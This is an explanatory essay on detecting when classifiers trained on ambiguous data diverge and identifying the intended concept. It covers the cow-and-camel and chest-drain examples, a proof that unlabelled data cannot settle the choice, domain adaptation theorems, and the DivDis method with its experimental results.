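# Detecting that learned concepts diverge and identifying which one was intended

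## Two questions about an ambiguous training set

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to each input, and a machine-learning classifier learns its rule from examples that people have labelled. Sometimes the examples fit more than one rule. Suppose every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier that goes by the animal and one that goes by the background will both get every label right. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses this as its running example. Suppose both classifiers are then run on new, unlabelled photographs, one of which shows a cow in a desert.

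| Photograph | In the training set? | Animal classifier | Background classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Yes | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | Yes | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | No | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | No | camel | cow |

We can ask whether the classifiers disagree about the new photographs, and which of them matches what the people who labelled the training set had in mind. Comparing the outputs answers the first question, since the desert cow gets two different labels, but it doesn't answer the second. In a training file the labels are usually 0 and 1, and someone who wanted to sort holiday pictures by terrain could have produced exactly the same file. The intention may look obvious here, but only because the table spells the labels out.

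Lee and colleagues point out that one labelled photograph of a cow in a desert would resolve the ambiguity, and that such a label is information from outside the stage that found the two classifiers. A short proof shows why more unlabelled photographs cannot replace that label.

Some vocabulary helps to keep the two questions apart. A *concept* is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input, including inputs that nobody has collected yet: "contains a cow" is one, "has a grassy background" is another. The *intended concept* is the one that the people who supplied the labels want the system to apply to new inputs. The labelled training examples are the *source data*. Inputs from the new setting, unlabelled unless someone labels them, are the *target data*. A *candidate* is a classifier that fits the source data and might or might not match the intended concept. (For a system that learns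 to act, a candidate can also be a reward function, which scores what the system does.)

The *detection step* finds candidates that fit the source data but disagree on target data, and the *identification step* determines which candidate matches the intended concept. A *disagreement point* is an input that two candidates label differently, and the *disagreement rate* is the share of target inputs that are disagreement points. For example, if 1,000 new photographs include 60 cows on sand and 40 camels on grass, the animal and background classifiers have a disagreement rate of 10%.

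### Why the source data leave the choice open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training setting. The source data then fit several candidates that behave differently elsewhere. The usual safeguard of testing on labelled data set aside from training doesn't reveal the problem, because the photographs set aside also show cows on grass. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, in some cases between networks that differed only in the random seed at the start of training.

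The source data only weakly constrain how classifiers behave on target inputs. If two two-label classifiers are each wrong on at most a share ε of source inputs, they disagree on at most 2ε of those inputs, because they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. With an error rate of 1%, that is 2%. This bound doesn't apply to target inputs, where they can disagree on up to 100%.

Some bad shortcuts are not cases of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may rest on things the photograph does not show, so a network that ignored the ink would predict the training labels less well. In the cows and camels example, the shortcut and the intended feature predict the training labels equally well.

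Whether the source labels can distinguish two concepts depends on how the concepts are correlated. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) separates complete from incomplete correlation. Under *complete correlation*, both concepts give the same label to every source example, so the labels don't favour either one. The correlation is incomplete if the training set contains even a few exceptions, such as labelled cows on sand. Most earlier work on misleading correlations assumes that such exceptions exist and gives them extra weight in training, which is impossible when the correlation is complete.

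Ordinary training still returns a single classifier, and which one depends largely on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the labels. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset to expose this bias. Each image stacks two pictures, either a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck, and either half is enough to predict the label. Performance fell to the level of guessing when the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, but stayed perfect when they shuffled the vehicles. The networks had learned only the digits, and neither averaging several networks nor training them against adversarial inputs changed this. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports finding networks that do use the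 vehicle half of the same images.

Would more training data help? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a formula that bears on this. They model a network as a compressor that picks the candidate *p* with the lowest total cost

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the candidate, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the candidate's imperfect predictions cost. A complex feature *c* displaces a simple feature *s* once

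N > (L(c) − L(s)) / (D(s) − D(c)).

If the complex feature predicts the labels better than the simple one, an ideal compressor will switch to it given enough data. Under complete correlation, both features predict the source labels equally well, so no amount of source data will cause the switch. Real networks are not ideal compressors, but in the paper's tests on coloured digits, the features that networks used changed with the amount of data much as the theory predicts.

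The simple feature may still be the intended one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes experiments with digit images in which one extra pixel also predicts the label. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature, and the standard training algorithm, which has a stronger simplicity bias, did better than a newer one called Muon. When the pixel was brightened, Muon did better. The bias favors whichever feature dominates the images, whether or not that feature was intended.

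Because of simplicity bias, a single network's confidence is also a poor guide to whether the training set is ambiguous. Shah and colleagues note that a network can be highly confident even when several features it ignores contradict the one it uses. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes the consequence for active learning, in which a system asks people to label the inputs it is least certain about. After training on data with a misleading correlation, a classifier is confidently wrong over a large region, so the system never requests labels there. It requests them for uncertain points that the classifier already gets right. The detection step therefore compares at least two candidates instead of relying on one candidate's uncertainty.

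### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The standard medical example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on 112,120 public chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed came without a drain. The team then measured the AUC separately for cases with and without a drain. The AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random positive X-ray above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

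This is the opposite of what a hospital needs, because a patient with a drain is already being treated and is usually out of danger, while an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

The network had apparently picked up something besides the chest drain. A pure drain detector would do no better than guessing on patients without drains, and the network's score of 0.77 on those patients is well above guessing. Drains appeared in 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set, so the correlation there was incomplete. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) later overstated the problem by describing the network as a chest drain detector and its classification as useless.

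A simple version of the cow problem is an archive of chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung has a chest drain and no other patient does. A classifier that detects collapsed lungs and one that detects drains would both fit this archive perfectly. On X-rays from an emergency department, they would disagree about patients whose collapsed lungs have not been treated, the ones who most need to be identified. This disagreement is a useful warning, but it isn't enough to determine which classifier to use. The hospital needs the lung classifier, because relying on the drain classifier would send untreated patients home. An auditor counting treated patients would need the drain classifier, even though the X-rays, labels and pattern of disagreement would be the same.

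Newer systems do not clearly avoid the problem. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that learn by matching X-rays with text. Five detected pneumothorax better when a drain was present. The exception, CXR-CLIP, did no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on another X-ray collection, so its lack of a gap is weak evidence that it avoids the shortcut. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal features of MedCLIP, another of the six, and measured a much smaller gap: an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. It still found signs of the shortcut in how the model's confidence rose through its later layers. However, the drain labels were unreliable. For patients without pneumothorax, they came from an automatic labeller, and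 three of five images that the team inspected showed a drain that the labels had missed.

Novelty detectors are no substitute for comparing the candidates. Both candidates may give the same label to an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner, yet disagree on a collapsed lung without a drain, which makes an ordinary-looking X-ray. Novelty detectors can also miss unfamiliar inputs. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) reports that detectors that measure distance from the training data catch stark outliers but struggle with subtle changes in how a hospital takes its images, and those changes can also degrade a classifier.

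### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Oxford company Aligned AI, came to the same problem from AI safety. In a post written with Rebecca Gorman, Armstrong defines *model splintering* as what happens when features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in the move to another. The remedy, *concept extrapolation*, is to extend the concept to the new model. When the concept is a goal, a preference or a reward function, the terms are *value splintering* and *value extrapolation*.

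Franklin, Armstrong and colleagues illustrate splintering with the definition of death. People could once define death as the stopping of the heart, because permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay reliably went with it. Medicine has since broken that correlation, so a police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons.

A commenter on the post with Gorman asked how splintering differs from underspecification. The two overlap, but underspecification is present in the source data and training procedure before anything changes, while splintering happens when the world, or the system's model of it, changes and features that used to occur together no longer do. Splintering is also the wider idea, because it covers both cases like the desert cow, where people know what they meant and the system does not, and cases like death, where people had to revise the concept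 themselves.

Daniels and colleagues formalize concept extrapolation as the problem of producing a classifier that reproduces the intended concept on the target data, given only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They concede that when the concepts are completely correlated, these data do not determine which one was intended. So they work on a related problem, which they call diverse generalization. The aim is to learn a set of classifiers, one for each correlated concept, and leave the choice among them for later.

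Armstrong had made the same distinction in an earlier remark, dividing concept extrapolation into two stages, generating the possible extrapolations and then choosing among them. Armstrong said the work would focus mostly on the first stage, because the options have to exist before anyone can choose and because a concept such as liberty might have no unambiguous choice. This order is sensible, but a method can succeed at generating extrapolations without identifying whether the intended concept was the cow or the meadow.

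Choosing between the candidate concepts requires another source of information. One source is true labels for a few target inputs, ideally disagreement points. Another is a person's answer about the candidates themselves, for instance that the system should sort by animal. A third is a *prior over concepts*, a weighting of the candidates set before anyone sees a label from the target setting. Simplicity bias acts as such a prior, so someone who trains one network in the ordinary way and deploys it has already chosen a concept, usually without noticing.

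Daniels and colleagues suggest keeping the whole set of classifiers instead of choosing one, and using their disagreements to measure uncertainty. Such a system would still label the cow on grass and the camel on sand, but would report the cow in the desert as uncertain.

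## Why unlabelled inputs cannot show which concept was meant

A system that keeps both classifiers will stay uncertain about the cow in the desert however many unlabelled photographs it receives. More photographs can reveal more disagreement points and improve the estimate of the disagreement rate, but under complete correlation they don't favour either concept. The proof compares two imaginary worlds.

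In world 1, the people who labelled the source photographs meant concept A, "contains a cow". In world 2, they meant concept B, "has a grassy background". The two concepts are completely correlated in the source photographs, so both worlds have the same source labels. Assume both worlds also have the same target photographs, because people gathered them without regard to what the labellers meant.

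Now run any learning procedure on these data. It receives the same input in both worlds, so it returns the same classifier, h. At a disagreement point such as the cow on sand, h has only two labels to choose from, so it matches one concept and contradicts the other, which makes it right in one world and wrong in the other. Adding up over all target inputs gives

error in world 1 + error in world 2 = r + 2w ≥ r,

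where r is the disagreement rate and w is the share of target inputs on which A and B agree but h contradicts them both. Two numbers that sum to at least r cannot both be below r/2, so in at least one world h mislabels r/2 of the target inputs or more. If r = 0.4, that is 20%.

| What h does at disagreement points (r = 0.4) | Error if A was meant | Error if B was meant |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the animal | 0% | 40% |
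| Sides with the background | 40% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 20% on average | 20% on average |

The argument applies to any procedure, including clustering, ensembles and networks pretrained on a billion other images, provided the pretraining was the same in both worlds. If the procedure uses random numbers, the bound applies to its average error. With more than two possible labels, h can be wrong in both worlds at the same disagreement point, so the sum of its errors in the two worlds can be larger but never smaller.

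A procedure that always favours the animal concept makes no mistakes in world 1, which may well be the world we live in. But it succeeds there because it was set to favour that concept before it received the photographs, and the same setting gives a 40% error rate in world 2.

Unlabelled inputs can't show how accurate a given classifier is, either. The animal classifier is 100% accurate in world 1 and 60% accurate in world 2, on identical data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier, its target accuracy is identifiable only if the source data, the target inputs and any assumptions about the shift together determine how target inputs get their labels.

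The same paper introduces a practical estimator of target error. It finds the confidence threshold below which the share of source examples equals the classifier's source error, then uses the share of target inputs below that threshold as its estimate. On the paper's benchmarks, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. But it would estimate a low error in both worlds for a background classifier that was confident in the desert, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like any other, must fail on some kinds of shift.

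### The same argument in terms of probability

Bayes' rule gives the same result for someone who thinks one concept more likely than the other. Write S for the labelled source data and U for the unlabelled target inputs. Then

P(A | S, U) / P(B | S, U) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(S, U | A) / P(S, U | B)].

Suppose the prior probability is 0.7 for concept A and 0.3 for concept B. Both concepts produce the same source labels, and the target inputs are equally probable under either, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay at 0.7 to 0.3 however many unlabelled photographs the learner sees.

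A prior can still be useful. With r = 0.4, choosing A gives an average error of 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, compared with 20% for tossing a coin. But this average is only as reliable as the 0.7 prior, and the photographs provide no way to check that.

Now suppose someone labels one disagreement point, and that this person gets 10% of labels wrong. If the label favours B, it had a probability of 0.9 if B was meant and 0.1 if A was meant, so

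P(B | label) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

One fallible label has raised the probability of B from 30% to about 79%. A second label favouring B, with an independent chance of error, would raise it to about 97%. A label for a cow on grass would not change the probability, because both concepts predict that label equally well.

### When the inputs do carry information

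The proof assumed that the target photographs would be the same whichever concept the labellers meant, which can be false. Someone who wants to sort animals will probably collect pictures with animals in them, while someone who wants to sort terrain may include empty landscapes.

As an invented example, suppose 20% of a terrain sorter's photographs show no animal, compared with 1% of an animal sorter's. A single empty meadow among the target inputs then favours B by 20 to 1. Starting from the same prior, the probability of B rises to 0.06 / 0.067, or about 90%, which is higher than it was after the fallible label.

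So unlabelled inputs can help to identify the intended concept if their distribution depends on it. But the 20% and 1% figures are assumptions about how people collect photographs, and the photographs alone can't confirm them. If the target inputs came from a roadside camera that takes a picture every hour, the empty meadow would not be evidence of what the labellers meant.

A related exception comes from semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) hypothesised that whether the unlabelled examples help depends on the direction of causation, and supported this by reanalysing results from three earlier studies. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains the reasoning. If the input causes the label, and the mechanism that produces the label is independent of how the inputs are distributed, then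 extra inputs contain no information about that mechanism. If the label causes the input, the distribution of inputs should contain information about the labels. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) uses Bayesian methods to reach the same conclusion about the first case, and finds that extra inputs may slow learning down.

Chest X-rays seem to belong to the favourable case, because a collapsed lung affects how the X-ray looks. Unlabelled X-rays might therefore fall into groups that match the diagnosis. But a chest drain also affects how an X-ray looks, so the images could group by drain as well as by lung. These groups would be the same for a hospital that wants to find collapsed lungs and an auditor who wants to count treated patients. They are useful for finding candidate concepts, but choosing between the candidates requires a further assumption. Daniels and colleagues,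 for example, assume that the boundaries of human concepts run through regions with little data.

### The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

The two-world argument has a well-known relative in the theory of domain adaptation, the problem of using labelled data from one setting to do well in another. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study a learner that has labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, as here. They examine three assumptions that people commonly make:

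- the source and target inputs have similar distributions;
- some classifier in the class under consideration does well in both settings;
- no input changes its label between settings, an assumption known as *covariate shift*.

Earlier work showed that the first two assumptions are enough for learning to succeed. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift can't replace either of them. If either is missing, then for every learner and every sample size there is a case in which the learner has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half of the target inputs.

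One of their constructions uses evenly spaced points on a line. The source data contain only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target data contain only the even-numbered ones. Any stretch of the line holds nearly the same share of each set, so the two sets of inputs look alike. Every target point has the label 1 in one version of the problem and 0 in the other. Covariate shift holds in both versions because no point occurs in both the source and target data. The learner can't tell the versions apart, so its error rates in the two versions sum to 1. This is the two-world bound with r = 1.

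The cow problem violates the first assumption. For every pair of classifiers in the class, the paper compares the share of inputs on which they disagree in each setting. The distance between the two sets of inputs is twice the largest difference between these shares. The animal and background classifiers disagree on none of the source inputs and on a share r of the target inputs, so the distance is at least 2r. If r = 0.4, the distance is at least 0.8, out of a maximum of 2. The second assumption holds because whichever classifier was intended is perfect in both settings.

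Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate this distance, so it can be used in the detection step. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that estimating how well the best single classifier does in both settings usually requires some target labels.

Ben-David and colleagues also show how using unlabelled inputs to choose a classifier can go wrong. Reweighting, a popular technique, gives extra weight to source examples that resemble the target inputs. In a version of their example, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each classifier assigns label 1 below some cut-off and label 0 above it. The source inputs are spread evenly over the range, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. The target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.

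Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7 and labels every target input 0. Reweighting moves the cut-off to 1 and labels them all 1. This raises accuracy on the target inputs from 0% to 100% if their true labels are 1, but lowers it from 100% to 0% if labels in that region have changed to 0 since training. The learner receives the same data in both cases.

Garg and colleagues discuss two standard assumptions that are strong enough to determine the target labels, but the photograph that reveals the disagreement, a cow on sand, violates both. The first is covariate shift with the added condition that every kind of target input also occurs in the source data, which contains no cows on sand. The second is *label shift*, under which the proportions of cows and camels may change but cows must look the same as they did in training.

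Unlabelled target inputs are more useful where the source labels cover the same ground. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that they help in some such settings, although the cost can be high. One of their theorems, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* restates, concerns a learner that has to choose between just two classifiers, one that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1. One of them is perfect on the target data, so a single correct target label would settle the matter. Without it, the learner needs at least

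√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|)

source and target examples in total, where |X| is the number of possible inputs, ε is the error it may make and δ is the probability with which it may fail. For a million possible inputs and ε = δ = 0.1, that is 775 examples in place of one label.

For example, suppose half of all possible inputs have the label 0 and half have the label 1. The source data cover both halves, but the target data come from only one. If an unlabelled target input also appears in the source data, its label there shows which half the target data come from, but such overlaps are rare in a large domain. Under complete correlation, no overlap occurs at a disagreement point, because the source data contain no disagreement points.

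Source labels from several settings can sometimes replace target labels. Invariant learning methods look for features whose relation to the label stays the same across labelled environments, such as different farms. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a quantity γ to measure how differently the environments shift the misleading features. If γ = 0, the stable features can be unidentifiable even with unlimited data. For example, if all the cows stand on the same grass, photographs from ten farms are no more useful for separating cow from grass than photographs from one.

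The stable feature can be recovered when γ is above zero and the environments differ in enough ways. In one setting that Zhou and colleagues analyse, the amount of data needed is proportional to 1/γ², so halving the difference between environments quadruples it. They also construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find the stable feature from a reasonable amount of data, but no fast algorithm can if a certain search problem is as hard as they assume. Invariant learning also assumes that the labellers meant the stable feature.

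### How many answers identification takes

If the data can't show which concept was meant, someone has to answer questions about it. In the easiest case, N candidates are still possible and the person answers yes-or-no questions without error. There are 2^k possible series of k answers, so telling all N candidates apart takes at least log₂ N answers in the worst case. That is one answer for two candidates, three for eight and ten for a thousand.

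This minimum can be reached only if each question splits the remaining candidates about evenly. Asking for a photograph's label is a yes-or-no question that may split them unevenly. If each of eight candidates disagrees with the others on just one photograph of its own, each label may eliminate only one candidate, and the search can take seven labels instead of three.

People also make mistakes. Suppose there are two candidates, each label at a disagreement point has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and the candidate that matches more of the labels wins. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the probability of picking the wrong candidate after m labels to

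exp(−2m(0.5 − 0.1)²) = exp(−0.32m).

This falls below 5% at m = 10. A bound in the appendix to Lee and colleagues' paper gives 14 for the same case, because it allows for overestimating or underestimating either classifier's accuracy. Both numbers are sufficient, but three labels are enough, since an exact calculation shows that their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

Whether the labelling mistakes are independent matters more than which bound is used. If the person labelling the photographs has misunderstood the task and goes by the background, the background classifier will match the labels better, and collecting a hundred labels instead of ten will not correct this.

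All these counts assume that the labels fall on disagreement points. Someone who labels target inputs at random will waste many labels. With r = 0.1, the probability that m random inputs include no disagreement point is 0.9^m, which first drops below 5% at m = 29. With r = 0.01, this takes 299 inputs. At r = 0.1, collecting ten useful labels would take about 100 random ones on average. Running the detection step first avoids this waste by finding inputs where a label would distinguish the candidates.

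The counts also assume that the person can tell which label is right. This is in doubt in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where a system may know things that its overseers cannot check. The counts further assume that the intended concept is among the candidates, but candidates can disagree with each other and all be poor. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, consider the search for candidates the most critical stage because no later choice can make up for missing the intended one.

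Suppose a hospital has two candidate detectors for collapsed lungs, one that responds to chest drains and one that responds to a mark left by the ward's portable scanner. A radiologist labels X-rays on which they disagree, and the hospital keeps whichever does better. The only possible labels are "collapse" and "no collapse", so one detector is always right when the two disagree, and no single label on these X-rays can show that both are wrong. A label on an X-ray where they agree can show this. For example, if a patient with a collapsed lung has no chest drain yet and is X-rayed on another machine, both detectors answer "no collapse" and the radiologist's label contradicts them both. It therefore makes sense to label a few inputs where the candidates agree, even though those labels don't help choose between them.

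## DivDis: labelling the inputs on which classifiers disagree

The cow and camel example comes from DivDis, the first method to give the detection and identification steps separate names, "diversify" and "disambiguate". Lee and colleagues posted the paper in February 2022 and published it a year later at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference.

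### Training heads to differ

A neural network that classifies images usually has a large body, which turns the image into a list of features, and a small final layer called a head, which turns the features into a label. A DivDis network has one body and several heads (two by default), and each head is a candidate classifier. Because the heads share the body, adding another takes little extra compute.

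Training minimises a sum of three terms:

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ),

where fᵢ is the i-th head, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count. The first term is cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a head's predicted probabilities fit the labels. It keeps every head accurate on the source data. The second term pushes the heads apart on the target inputs, and the third stops them from doing so in a trivial way. Neither needs target labels.

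The second term is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. Let p(a, b) be the share of target inputs on which the first head answers a and the second answers b, and let p(a) and p(b) be the shares for each head alone. Then

L_MI = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

which is zero when the two heads' answers are statistically independent.

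Rewarding the heads simply for giving different answers could produce a classifier and its exact opposite, a case Lee and colleagues describe. Suppose one head classifies by the background and the other gives the reverse answer on every target photograph. They disagree everywhere, but both rely on the background, so neither is an animal classifier. The second head can still fit the source labels if the target photographs look different enough that the network can reverse its answers only there, perhaps because they come from another camera. Mutual information is as high for this pair as for two identical heads, because in both cases one head's answer determines the other's.

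| Two heads on target data, each answering "cow" half the time | Disagreement rate | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0% | 1 bit |
| Exact opposites | 100% | 1 bit |
| Animal and background, unrelated in the target data | 50% | 0 bits |
| Animal and background, 10% of photographs breaking the pattern | 10% | 0.53 bits |

The last row shows a drawback of this choice. When exceptions are rare, the correct pair of classifiers doesn't minimise the mutual information, and training pushes the classifiers towards disagreeing more often than the real concepts do. Daniels and colleagues note that DivDis works best when the concepts are uncorrelated in the target data.

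The third term compares the share of each label in a head's target predictions with a distribution that the experimenter chooses. Without this term, a head could fit the source data and then label every target photograph "cow". A constant label carries no information about the other head's prediction, so the mutual information would be zero. Lee and colleagues suggest using the label proportions of the source data if the experimenter expects the target proportions to be similar. This requires a small assumption about the target labels before any have been seen.

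A toy problem with points on a plane as inputs shows what the training does. The source data contain only the upper left quarter, labelled 0, and the lower right quarter, labelled 1, so a vertical boundary and a horizontal one both fit. The target data cover all four quarters. The two heads learned similar boundaries for about the first 100 training steps, then separated, with one ending up with the vertical boundary and the other with the horizontal one. With 20 heads, each restricted to a straight line, the boundaries spread over the whole range of lines that fit the source data. Networks that Lee and colleagues trained independently on a three-dimensional version did not spread out, and each used a roughly equal mix of the three dimensions.

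### Three ways to choose a head

Lee and colleagues offer three ways to get the outside information that choosing a head requires.

By default, DivDis collects labels for the target inputs on which its heads disagree most. It scores each input by adding up the distances between the heads' predictions, so inputs on which the heads are confident and opposed score highest. If one head gives the desert cow a 98% probability of being a cow and the other gives it 3%, the score is 0.95. A blurry photograph with probabilities of 55% and 45% scores only 0.10. Someone labels the highest-scoring inputs, 16 by default, and the method selects the head that gets the most of them right. This assumes that a labeller is available after training and can label whichever inputs are chosen.

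Labelling a random sample of target inputs is easier to organise because people can do it before training. But it takes more labels, since labels on inputs where the heads agree don't help choose between the heads.

In the third option, a person looks at heat maps for source images and judges which head relies on the right part of the picture, so no target inputs need labels. Lee and colleagues made the heat maps with Grad-CAM, which shades the regions of an image that contribute most to a prediction. They tried this on the stacked digit and vehicle images of Shah and colleagues. On a random source image, both heads predicted the same label, but the first head's map highlighted the digit and the second's the vehicle. Lee and colleagues knew they wanted the classifier to use the vehicle, so this one image was enough to choose the second head.

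They describe this as using nothing beyond what the training used. It required no extra data, but it did require knowing that the vehicle was the intended feature, which neither the images nor the labels specify. Someone who wanted a digit reader would have chosen the other head from the same two maps. Here a person supplies the missing information by answering a question about the candidates instead of labelling an input.

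Lee and colleagues also suggest automating the comparison with the outlines or boxes that some image collections already include around objects. Whoever chose what to outline then determines which head is selected. Boxes around the cows favour the animal head, while boxes around the meadows would favour the other head.

### How far heat maps can be trusted

A heat map shows which part of an image a head uses, but that is not always enough to tell which feature the head detects. One of Lee and colleagues' test sets consists of photographs of celebrities in which an open mouth always goes with lipstick. Heat maps for an open-mouth detector and a lipstick detector would presumably both highlight the lips.

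Evidence also suggests that people can't be relied on to spot shortcuts in explanations. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to depend on a planted signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). They asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants saw explanations of the classifier's predictions, and the researchers told only one group which misleading signals to look for. None of the three kinds of explanation was effective for participants without that warning. With the warning, only one kind was effective, and only for visible signals. That kind tests whether a classifier depends on a concept the user names, so the user must already suspect the right one. The study's heat maps also raised false alarms about classifiers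 that did not use the signal.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, looked for the cause of such false alarms. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The first group of networks did learn the shortcut, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. But five popular heat-map methods highlighted the watermark for all three groups, including the networks that had never seen one in training. Whether a test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

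Neither study tested Grad-CAM. *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a 2026 textbook, tests it on a network that had learned to call any picture with a white square in the corner a car. It reports that the Grad-CAM map peaked on that corner in every image with the square and in 92% of images without it. It adds that such tools work only for someone who knows to check. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected.

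DivDis makes the inspector's task easier than it was in most of these experiments. Both heads process the same image, so a conspicuous object should get about the same amount of shading in both maps, and any difference between the maps should come from the heads. The second map also suggests the shortcut, so the inspector doesn't have to think of it unprompted. But the inspector still has to know which feature is the right one.

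### What the experiments found

Most of the evidence comes from standard datasets that Lee and colleagues made harder. One is Waterbirds, which consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the original training set, 240 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. Lee and colleagues removed these, so the background matched the type of bird in every training image. The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that a classifier handles worst. A classifier that uses only the background scores 0%, and random guessing scores 50%.

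| Method, on fully correlated Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Ordinary ensemble of two | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble of two, then selection with target labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The last two rows use the same selection procedure but differ by 46 points, because selection can only return one of the candidates it receives. Two networks that start from different random numbers share the same simplicity bias, so both rely on the background, and the labels can only be used to pick the one that relies on it slightly less. In this test, using the target labels added about one point when the ensemble contained no good bird classifier.

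Once a good candidate exists, very few labels are enough to find it. On Waterbirds and on celebrity photographs, both with complete correlation, DivDis with four target labels beat two other methods that had 128 each. One added the labelled exceptions to the training set. The other trained a network normally, then refitted its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Both have to teach the network a new feature from 128 examples, whereas DivDis uses its four to choose between two trained classifiers. Unlike the other two, DivDis also trained on unlabelled target photographs that include birds on the wrong backgrounds, which gave it an advantage.

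On the digits and vehicles, one label, on the image where DivDis's two heads disagreed most, was enough to identify the better head, while labelling random images took up to 32 labels. The chosen head was right on just over 75% of target images, compared with about 50% for earlier methods.

A harder version of this test has more concepts than heads. Each image is a two-by-two collage of a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object, and all four predict the label perfectly in the source data. Lee and colleagues checked how well the best head in each network could classify images by each of the four.

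| Feature | DivDis, 2 heads | DivDis, 4 heads | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Object photograph | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

If the labellers had meant the object photograph, even the best of four heads would have done little better than chance, and no number of labels could have improved the choice. Lee and colleagues say that using the right number of heads is crucial. That number is easy to choose for a collage built from four known parts, but nobody can count the concepts in a hospital archive in advance. An earlier method, which separates networks by their internal gradients instead of their outputs, reached 58.4% on the object photographs with 16 networks. When Lee and colleagues doubled the resolution of the images, this method found only the digit.

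Making heads disagree can also reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues built four completely correlated tasks from the celebrity photographs, and DivDis did worse than ordinary training on one of them, in which the label was wavy hair and the misleading feature was high cheekbones. Its worst-group accuracy was 67.1%, against 71.9% for ordinary training and 83.7% for Group DRO, a method that focuses on the worst-performing group. Perhaps wavy hair was already the easier feature to learn, in which case simplicity bias would have helped ordinary training.

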